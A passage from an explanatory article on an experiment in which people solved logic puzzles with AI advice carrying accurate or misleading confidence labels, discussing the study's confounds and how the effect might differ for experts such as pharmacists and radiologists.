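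People's opinions of the AI would not have revealed the problem. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated its help at 2.21 when its confidence labels were accurate and 2.09 when they were not. Ratings differed much more between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87). People apparently valued advice more for sounding sure than for having an accurate label.

The labels may not explain the whole difference between 20 points and 2. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets contained different puzzles, and one set may have been easier to correct. The mix of right and wrong advice also matters, because right advice can raise a person's score while wrong advice mostly can't. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problems with using fixed puzzles in a fixed order. No group saw the AI's answers without confidence labels, so the experiment can't show whether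 misleading labels were worse than none, only that they were much less helpful than accurate ones.

### From logic puzzles to expert review

The effect is probably smaller for experts. The AI solved half the puzzles, about twice the share that people solved in the pilot, so most participants could gain a lot by knowing when to follow it. A radiologist or pharmacist already gets most cases right, so accurate confidence from the AI can add only a few percentage points, though these may matter far more than points on a puzzle.

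Experts also have better ways to test an answer. A lawyer can look up a clause and a pharmacist can compare the pills, while someone who can't solve a logic puzzle has little to go on except the AI's answer and its label. A misleading label should influence experts less when they can see that the answer is wrong. But they may still use the label to decide whether to check, so their expertise protects them least when they have too little time to check everything.

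Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's answer, which may have made them harder to mislead. Confident errors might do more damage in ordinary review, where people often start from the AI's version.

Someone who uses the same system every day might learn to ignore its inaccurate confidence labels, if they find out which outputs were wrong. Participants saw only 20 puzzles, so they had little chance to learn this. A reviewer who does learn to ignore the labels may keep ignoring them after the developer has fixed them.

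AI can lead experts into mistakes too. Faulty AI misled expert clinicians in the skin cancer study described earlier, and the pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty rejected more of the correctly filled bottles when its advice was right. The puzzle study is good reason to expect that misleading confidence will also affect experts, though their loss may not be 18 percentage points.
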